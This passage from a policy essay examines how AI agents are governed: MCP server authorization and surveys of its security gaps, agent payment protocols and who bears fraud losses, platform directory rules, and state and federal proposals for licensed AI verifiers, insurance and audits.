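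*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026), a post for the foundation, describes the July changes as clarifying established practices, with no fundamentally new concepts. Developers who choose to use authorization in MCP now face stricter requirements, but no version has required them to use it.

A server that gives out weather forecasts doesn't need a login, and a server running on the user's own computer can get its credentials another way. A narrower rule could require authorization only when a tool reads private data or changes something. MCP's basic rule doesn't make this distinction, and a server that lets such tools run without authorization can still connect.

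### What surveys of live servers found

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used security search engines to find 7,973 live MCP servers. About 41% offered their tools without authentication, 30% used OAuth, and 29% used fixed keys or tokens.

The first figure makes the danger look somewhat greater than it is. In a random sample of the open servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database that somebody had mistakenly put online without a login. Anyone could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses.

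The researchers also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. These 119 were about 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey, and the tests excluded 316 with strict corporate access controls, so the typical OAuth server may be safer.

The most common flaws involved dynamic client registration and affected 96.6% of the tested servers. This feature lets an agent register with a server it has never dealt with, but it also lets an attacker register a malicious client. The March 2025 version of MCP strongly recommended the feature because registering every agent by hand would slow adoption. The 96.6% figure is high partly because the researchers tested only servers that supported the feature.

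In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated dynamic registration. Under the preferred replacement, a client identifies itself with a secure web address that holds its description. Servers can keep using the old method for now. Because the industry had converged on MCP, a risky feature spread widely, but the maintainers could later start removing it in one place. The survey came out in May, so it can't show whether the July rules helped.

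Hosting companies may influence whether servers require authentication more than the specification does. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) examined servers hosted by Smithery, a company that puts its own login system in front of every server. None of them allowed access without authentication, compared with 35% of servers hosted elsewhere, though that second group was apparently small, since it contained only seven open servers. Hosting is still a convincing explanation, because Smithery's customers got authentication by default. Both studies describe OAuth as mandatory under MCP, which overstates what the specification requires.

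### How a shopping agent proves that it has permission

An online shop normally assumes that a person with a card is placing the order. If an agent places it, the shop and the bank need to know whether the agent is legitimate, whether the shopper approved this purchase, and whether the agent followed its instructions. The main payment protocols address different parts of this problem.

Suppose a shopper asks an agent to buy running shoes for less than $120. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as launched in September 2025, the shopper signs a digital "mandate" that records the request, and the shop signs the contents of the cart. If the shopper is present, they also sign for that exact cart. Otherwise, the agent can buy within the limits of the mandate. The latest version, AP2 0.2, adds specific support for purchases with no human present. Google gives the example of an agent that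 buys tickets the moment they go on sale.

Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and gives them payment tokens instead of card numbers. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, which keeps a tamper-proof log of what a user told an agent to do and when, according to The Paypers.

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, also from September 2025, is simpler. The shopper confirms the order in ChatGPT, and Stripe issues a token that works only for a particular seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. These restrictions limit the losses if the token is stolen. But the token mainly limits the payment, whereas AP2 also keeps a record of the shopper's original request.

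Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify an agent's identity. The agent signs its messages, and the shop checks the signature to confirm that Visa has approved the agent. This helps shops that block automated visitors because many are fraudulent. Visa handles the shopper's consent separately, through payment tokens and recorded instructions.

None of these methods can prove that the agent made a sensible purchase. If a fraudulent website fooled the agent into paying $119 for worthless shoes, every signature could still be valid.

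### Who bears the loss

Payment protocols produce evidence for disputes, but the law and card-network rules largely decide who bears the loss. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, and the networks usually waive that amount. In ordinary online fraud, the shop generally loses the goods and the payment, unless it used an extra identity check that shifts the loss to the card-issuing bank.

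Agents make it harder to say which payments are unauthorized. A stranger who steals a card number clearly has no permission, but a shopper who authorized an agent to spend $120 on shoes may have trouble disputing a bad purchase within that limit. If the agent spent $400, a signed mandate would help the shopper show that the agent had exceeded its permission, while a vague instruction such as "get me something nice" would help much less.

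An agent's developer can avoid paying for a loss that the agent caused. Card networks have contracts with banks, and banks have contracts with shops, but a company that only supplies the agent may not be party to any of these contracts. The shop could then have to refund the money even if a signed record showed that the agent had misread a clear instruction. The developer would have little financial reason to improve the agent unless a separate contract or a court made it pay.

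*EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a plan to let everyone involved in a card payment see what the consumer authorized. EMVCo belongs to the major card networks and maintains the technical standards for chip cards. *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group* (Adams, 2026) reports that about two dozen firms, including Visa and Mastercard, formed a group in August to standardize authorization and risk management for agent payments. Better evidence of what consumers authorized should make disputes easier to settle, but it doesn't determine how banks, shops and developers should divide the losses.

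### What the FIDO Alliance is trying to unify

In April 2026, Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for passkeys, which replace passwords. The alliance also received Verifiable Intent.

FIDO has divided the work between two groups. One, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI, is developing ways for a person to delegate authority to an agent and for a website to distinguish the agent's actions from the person's. The other works on payments and has chairs from Mastercard and Visa, according to the FIDO Alliance. Rivals are therefore negotiating with each other, but they haven't finished a common standard. FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* presents AP2 and Verifiable Intent as a starting point that members will evaluate and develop further.

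The initial contributions to FIDO didn't include the protocols from OpenAI and Stripe or from Visa, even though people from OpenAI and Visa help lead the groups. Google may gain from having moved first. Nawrocki (2026) observes that the donation, which Google framed as altruistic, also helps keep Google deeply embedded in agent payments. A company that donates a protocol no longer owns it, but its engineers know the design well and its products already support it.

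Other firms are connecting the systems without merging them. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports on one such effort. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Forms OpenAI and Tencent Partnerships to Drive Agentic Commerce* (2026) covers deals between companies from different original camps. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because that probably won't happen.

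If shops accept several protocols, a lenient one could put users of the others at risk. A thief with a stolen card would look for the protocol with the weakest checks, much as an attacker looks for the most careless certificate authority. A common minimum for proof of consent would reduce this problem even if the protocols stayed separate.

### How rival card-security programs became one standard

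The card networks have merged rival rules before. Around 2000, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB each had their own program to stop shops from leaking card numbers, with overlapping requirements. Visa made its program mandatory in 2001. In December 2004 the networks published a common standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and in September 2006 they founded a council to maintain it.

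There was little pressure on these programs to race to the bottom, because most shops wanted to accept several kinds of card and so had to satisfy several programs. A shop couldn't use Mastercard's approval in place of Visa's. Merging the programs saved shops duplicate work without removing a strict competitor. Deskhand's situation differs because a retailer may accept any one of several certificates.

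The council writes PCI DSS and approves assessors, but the card networks enforce it. A network can fine the bank that handles a shop's card payments, and the bank's contract usually lets it pass the fine on to the shop. The bank can also stop processing the shop's payments. Few retailers could survive that, so the threat is much more serious than losing a seal or certificate.

In December 2006, Visa announced new fines of up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline in 2007, and offered banks $20 million in rewards. It said it had fined banks $4.6 million that year, up from $3.4 million in 2005. Visa reported that the share of the largest US merchants with validated compliance rose from 36% to 77% over the following year. The fines probably contributed, but the rewards may have too, along with the news in January 2007 that hackers had stolen tens of millions of card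 numbers from the retailer TJX.

Staying compliant proved harder than passing an assessment. Verizon, which sells PCI assessments, checked organizations between their annual validations and found that the share meeting every requirement rose from 11% in 2012 to 55% in 2016, then fell to 28% in 2019. These figures suggest that many organizations prepared for the assessment and then let some controls lapse. They don't show that most had poor security, because the organizations differed from year to year and a single missed control counted as failure.

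Assessors also passed firms that hackers later broke into. Heartland Payment Systems, a payment processor, had validated its compliance before thieves stole data on roughly 130 million cards in 2008. Target had done so weeks before its breach in late 2013. After the Heartland breach, Visa executives said that no breached company had been found fully compliant at the time of its breach. That may have been true, but investigators look harder for failures after a breach than assessors do in an ordinary review. Treating every breach as proof of noncompliance also rules out using breaches as evidence that the standard itself is inadequate.

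This is partly because large merchants generally choose and pay their assessors, and most small merchants assess themselves by questionnaire. The networks were much better at getting merchants to accept a common standard than at checking whether they complied with it.

PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) concludes from the payments industry that standards become useful when they turn broad goals into technical requirements, common tests and evidence. PCI DSS had all of these, but many merchants did not comply until contracts included penalties. Card networks could write rules for agents into the same contracts, but they would still need a way to reach agent developers that have no contract with a bank.

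Making the careless party pay for losses can reduce fraud without detailed inspections. In October 2015 the US card networks shifted liability for certain counterfeit card fraud to whichever of the shop or the issuing bank had not adopted chip technology. Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with chip readers had fallen by 76% by the end of 2018. Thieves responded partly by moving online, where chips didn't help. A similar rule for agents might charge a loss to whichever shop, bank or developer ignored a valid limit in the shopper's mandate.

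### Review rules in two directories

Claude and ChatGPT have directories of outside tools that users can connect. These directories can require what MCP leaves optional.

In 2025, Anthropic's directory policy required developers to publish a privacy policy, give reviewers a test account, label tools that could change or delete data, and use OAuth if their remote server needed authentication. The policy barred servers that transferred money or carried out financial transactions for users. Deskhand's order-lookup tool could have qualified, but the policy would probably have excluded its refund tool.

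OpenAI opened its directory to submissions in December 2025 with similar rules on privacy, testing and labels. It also prohibited descriptions written to make ChatGPT choose one app over another. Apps could sell physical goods but not digital products such as subscriptions. OpenAI may have set that limit out of caution about fraud, or because it wanted to decide later how to take a share of digital sales.

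The labels are useful because an agent can ask for confirmation before it uses a tool marked as destructive. A false label could remove that protection, so someone has to check it. A directory's reviewer can test a tool before listing it, but the server usually runs on the developer's own computers, so the developer can change the tool later. Users can also often connect an unlisted server themselves. A directory therefore has less control than a browser that blocks a website for all its users.

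Readers cannot tell from either company's written rules how many submissions its reviewers reject or how often they recheck a tool, so reviews could become less strict without any change to the rules.

### When platforms gain from strict rules

A platform has good reason to be strict when a failure would hurt it. If a connector leaked users' email through Claude, many users would blame Anthropic even if another company had written the connector. Card networks have a similar reason to be strict, because they need people to feel confident enough to use their cards. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) argues that the most valuable position in business payments is shifting to whoever decides what payment software may do. The networks would lose that position if their rules allowed a lot of fraud.

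Other incentives favor sales volume. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform earns a 2% fee and that a group of poorly checked agents would bring in $100 million of sales, of which $5 million would be fraudulent. The platform would collect $2 million in fees, so it would profit from letting the agents in if it bore less than 40% of the fraud losses. Shops, banks and shoppers together would lose more than the platform gained. The platform's reputation might suffer later, but a platform racing to sign up shops before its rivals may accept that risk.

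A new directory also needs enough tools to attract users, so it might review tools lightly at first and become stricter once developers depend on it. But it could become more lenient if a rival directory grew quickly by accepting tools the first had rejected.

Strict rules can also keep out competitors. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and creating security risks. Perplexity replied that Amazon was bullying a competitor and wanted shoppers to keep seeing its ads. Both could be right, since Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing which visitors are agents and also has its own shopping agents.

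Apple faced a similar complaint over a privacy rule. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined it €150 million over a prompt that apps had to show before tracking users. The authority found that Apple had made consent needlessly complicated for other companies' apps and had hurt small publishers in particular, though it didn't object to the privacy goal.

Developers may have to follow a platform's security rule even if they consider it unfair, because most of their users are on that platform. Coffee farmers are in a similar position when their buyer writes the sustainability rules. Regulators and developers can at least ask whether the platform's own agents must pass the same tests as outside agents, and whether outside agents that pass are allowed on the platform.

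## Licensed private verifiers and legal minimum rules

A platform that writes rules for agents decides for itself how strict to be. Some lawmakers want government to set the minimum and leave the testing to competing private firms. Each firm would need a license, which the government could revoke if the firm's certificates proved unreliable. Two US states have enacted versions of this plan, and Congress is considering a third.

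### From regulatory markets to the IVO

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls the underlying idea "regulatory markets." Hadfield applied it to AI in a 2019 paper with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. Developers would have to buy oversight from private regulators that governments license and hold responsible for the results. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the recent bills to this idea and to a version by the policy analyst Dean Ball, in which developers could choose whether to seek certification. According to *Liability for misuse of models*, those that did would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a nonprofit that works with Hadfield, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

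The licensed firm is usually called an independent verification organization (IVO). Suppose a state decided that refund agents should make no more than one unauthorized payment in 10,000. One IVO might test Deskhand's agent with simulated thieves, while another might monitor its live refunds. Deskhand could hire either, and the state would judge both IVOs by how many unauthorized refunds their clients' agents later paid.

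The state would need to know what result it wanted but not how to test for it. Supporters consider this an advantage because developers understand their systems better than legislators do, and detailed rules soon go out of date. Hadfield adds in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) that many of the necessary tests don't exist yet. A few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the best independent work with whatever access they can negotiate. Licensed verifiers with paying clients could attract more money and talent to the problem.

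### Connecticut lets verifiers propose the minimum

Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot that will run from October 2027 to March 2031. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and companies can choose whether to take part. The act doesn't specify who pays the IVOs, so the companies seeking verification probably will.

Under the act, each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, how much risk is acceptable and how to measure that risk, and the department decides whether to approve the applicant. Five IVOs could therefore use five definitions of acceptable risk for a refund agent, and the effective minimum would be the weakest one the department had approved. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, however, describes the pilot as one in which the state sets the safety outcomes.

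A company sued for personal injury or property damage can use its verification as evidence if the harm falls within the IVO's approved scope. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency. IVOs may also assess privacy harms, but verification would probably not help Deskhand in a lawsuit over leaked addresses.

The department may revoke an IVO's approval if the IVO isn't independent or its process is misleading. It may also revoke approval if a verified model causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. But the department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts, and few serious failures may have been discovered by then.

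### California dropped the liability shield

California's SB 813 changed much more during the legislative process. The 2025 version would have given civil immunity to AI certified by a private body designated by the attorney general, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By June 2026 the bill no longer included immunity, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes a new plan for a state commission that would publish a minimum standard and a more demanding "advanced" one.

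Legislators then removed the commission and both standards. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the reduced version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026, although the Institute for Law & AI's essay describes the bill as having failed. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating IVOs. CIO Dive reports that Newsom also signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

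Companies don't have to hire an IVO, but those that do may pay it at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Before the bill passed, the software trade association BSA objected that it could create an expectation that companies need a state-designated IVO even where other checks would be more suitable.

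The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs. The procedures must cover false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, security lapses and signs of incompetence, but need not cover harm caused by a system the IVO had assessed. California has therefore set minimum rules for verifiers but not for the systems they verify, much as the EU regulates how sustainability labels operate without deciding how strict they must be.

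### The federal bill covers only the largest developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is stricter and much narrower. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. It would require a developer to retain a licensed IVO if, over three years, the developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

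The IVO would send reports to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The department could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, similar to the rechecks of factory auditors in Gujarat. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's use.

The developer would still choose its IVO. The bill bans pay that depends on the result of a separate annual audit, but it leaves the conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the department. It also defines acceptable safety as enough protection for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent IVOs could disagree widely about that balance, and a developer would have reason to hire the more optimistic one.

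Verification would not protect the developer from lawsuits, but the IVO would be immune from suits over catastrophes unless victims could prove willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms might take the work, since a single disaster could bankrupt them. However, this immunity would also remove one reason for an IVO to be careful.

The licensing rules partly make up for that. The department would have to revoke an IVO's license if a model the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to put its doubts in writing.

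| | Connecticut pilot | California SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Enacted; starts October 2027 | Enacted; criteria due by January 2028 | Pending in the House |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary | Required of the largest developers |
| Who picks the verifier | The company | The company | The developer |
| Who pays the verifier | Not specified | The company may | Not specified |
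| Who defines acceptable risk | Each verifier, with state approval | Nobody; verifiers propose their own measures | Congress, in general terms |
| Benefit in court | Evidence in some private suits | Relevant evidence | None for the developer; immunity for the verifier |
| Can harm cost the verifier its license? | Yes, at the state's discretion | Not a listed ground | Yes, unless the verifier had warned of the problem |

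Of the three, California's law most clearly covers ordinary agents, because it applies to AI systems with varying levels of autonomy that can influence physical or virtual environments. Connecticut's pilot covers "artificial intelligence models," which may or may not include the refund tool that Deskhand built around another company's model. The federal bill covers dangerous actions that a frontier model takes without meaningful human oversight, but only if they could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. None of them sets security requirements for ordinary business agents.

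The federal minimum could also act as a maximum, because the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for audits, transparency and incident reports related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office identifies laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. States could still regulate how companies such as Deskhand use AI.

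### Why a legal reward can make leniency more attractive

A safe harbor is legal protection for a company that meets certain conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) compares three ways to handle harms from agents: liability, immunity and no-fault compensation. Its case for immunity is that companies can be more open about their practices if openness doesn't expose them to lawsuits.

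Legislators can choose how much protection to offer. Full immunity is the strongest option. The law firm Pillsbury described the 2025 version of SB 813 as an affirmative defense, meaning the developer would have to show that it qualified for protection. Fathom proposes weaker protection, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers*. Courts would presume that a verified company had taken a heightened level of care, but the person suing could try to prove otherwise. Connecticut and California offer still less, because verification there is only one piece of evidence.

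Strong legal protection gives companies more reason to join, but it also weakens an important limit on lenient certifiers. In Lerner and Tirole's model, a certificate that is too easy to get is worthless because buyers stop believing it. Full immunity would make the same certificate valuable even if no buyer believed it. Bond ratings had a similar problem, because a generous rating could get a bond past a regulatory threshold whatever investors thought of it. California's legislators reduced the danger of a race to the bottom by dropping immunity, but they also gave companies less reason to hire an IVO.

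### The case for a race to the top

Supporters expect licensed verifiers to raise standards. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a paper posted on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website, argues that verification would make safety a competitive advantage. Products that fell short would lose their certificates, and verifiers would lose their licenses if they stopped being independent.

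The argument is most convincing when the government can measure results. Suppose two IVOs each have clients whose agents pay a million refunds a month. If the careful IVO's clients make one bad payment in 10,000 and the lenient IVO's clients make three, the state will see about 100 and 300 bad payments respectively within a month. It could revoke the lenient IVO's license before that IVO took many clients from its rival. IVOs would then have to compete by finding cheaper or better ways to prevent bad refunds. If somebody notices and reports the failures, a verifier judged by results can't hide careless work behind a good-looking report for long, the way an ordinary certifier can.

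Judging IVOs by their results doesn't work for catastrophes, because a regulator can't wait for several disasters to find out which IVO is careless. Yet the federal bill would require verification only for catastrophic risks. The states that cover everyday harms, where results are easier to count, make verification voluntary. Fathom thinks participation should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, but concedes that a competitive market fits the voluntary tier "more naturally than the mandatory one."

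A minimum also gives IVOs little reason to exceed it. If every licensed certificate looks the same to the retailer, Deskhand will choose the cheapest. The advanced standard that California dropped could have helped a stricter IVO stand out.

### Developers hiring their own referees

The Institute for Law & AI's main objection is that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers. Evidence from factory audits and bond ratings supports this concern. A license makes serious misconduct riskier for a verifier, but the verifier can still win clients by deciding unclear cases in their favor.

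Instead, the Institute proposes mandatory liability insurance. A developer would still choose its insurer, but the insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated the risk. A separate post from the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers may also invest in safety that individual companies would neglect. For example, a fire-resistant house also protects neighboring houses, and an insurer that covers most of the neighborhood gets much more of that benefit than the homeowner does.

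The same could apply to agents that share a weakness. If a test costs $200,000 and would save each of 40 vendors $10,000 in expected losses (invented figures), no vendor would pay for it alone. An insurer covering all 40 would save $400,000.

But insurers may not know enough to play this role. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers mostly priced the risk instead of making clients reduce it. Some insurers would rather avoid AI altogether. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by agents and chatbots.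 If too few insurers sold the required policy, a mandate could keep small vendors like Deskhand out of the market.

The largest losses could also exceed what any insurer can pay. Trout (2024), who has since joined AIUC, proposed that the government cover disasters and charge each large developer a fee based on its risk. The government would then have to estimate that risk, which requires the technical knowledge that IVOs are supposed to supply. Trout acknowledges that a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe either.

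Verification and insurance could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. If the insurer chose the IVO, the developer couldn't pick a lenient one, and the insurer would get the information it lacks. An insurer that wanted to win a big client might still accept a quick examination, but it would bear part of the cost if the examination missed something.

### Rules for more independent auditors

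Legislators could also keep the IVO model and change how verifiers get their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and use standard contract terms, so that developers can't shop for an easy examination. People who move between a developer and an auditor would have to wait before working on audits. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would check the auditors' work, and government would approve the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the accountants of companies listed on US stock exchanges.

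Brundage and colleagues also propose four assurance levels that show how thorough an audit was. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, though nobody can do this yet. The levels would help buyers tell careful audits from careless ones. Audit findings would also expire automatically when their assumptions stopped being true, for instance because the developer had changed the model.

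The paper is much less definite about who should pay for audits. It calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, but doesn't make any of them a main recommendation. According to Fathom, Anthropic's June 2026 proposal goes further because it includes pooled funding. OpenAI's proposal would let developers hire their own auditors.

Many of the paper's contributors have a stake in the outcome. They include staff of AIUC, Fathom, METR and Apollo Research, which sell, promote or carry out outside assessments. The proposals concern developers of the most advanced AI, and a full audit of that kind would probably cost far too much for a company like Deskhand.

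### The case for private standards without licenses

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, prefer voluntary standards that companies, researchers and civil society groups develop together. They call this approach "second-best" and compare it with regulation as it works in practice, because no regulator is at once expert, fast, democratic and cheap.

Private standards have an advantage in that comparison because the people who write them know the technology, can revise them quickly and can apply them across borders. Several standards can also compete, which lets companies learn which practices work best. A government that licensed only a few approaches in 2027 might exclude a better one invented in 2028. Mueller and Yoo recognize the risks of capture by industry and a race to the bottom, but think good procedures and government support can manage them.

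Much of their case rests on the success of standards for the internet, mobile networks and encryption. Many of those are compatibility standards, whose failures are much easier to notice than those of conduct standards. Encryption certificates did need outside checks, and those checks became stricter largely because browser makers required it.

Mueller and Yoo also mostly compare private standards with traditional regulation. Licensed verifiers fall between the two, and supporters claim they have some of the advantages of private standards. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the law. The stronger argument against licensing is that an agency might approve weak IVOs and give them official credibility. This could happen in Connecticut's pilot because applicants propose their own definitions of acceptable risk.

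### Procurement and lawsuits

A voluntary standard can also gain force without a licensing law if governments refuse to buy products that don't meet it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that public buyers require audits of frontier AI, with stricter rules for fields such as health and defense, and insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for their own purchases. A state agency could therefore insist that Deskhand have its live refund agent tested, even if no law required this of private buyers. But if the contract required only "an AI certificate," Deskhand would have an incentive to find the easiest one.

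Courts can give a voluntary standard legal force after something goes wrong. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already matter in US negligence cases because courts ask what was reasonable, which may be more than most companies do. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, for example, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after missing weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the tugboats' owner liable.

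By the same reasoning, a shopper's lawyer could cite OWASP's advice that a person should confirm sensitive actions, even if none of Deskhand's competitors followed it. That possibility gives vendors some reason to do more than the easiest certificate requires. California's SB 813 doesn't itself create liability solely for failing to follow a standard under it, so the lawyer would have to rely on other law, such as negligence. However, many victims will never learn that an agent caused their loss, and a lawsuit may cost more than a stolen refund.
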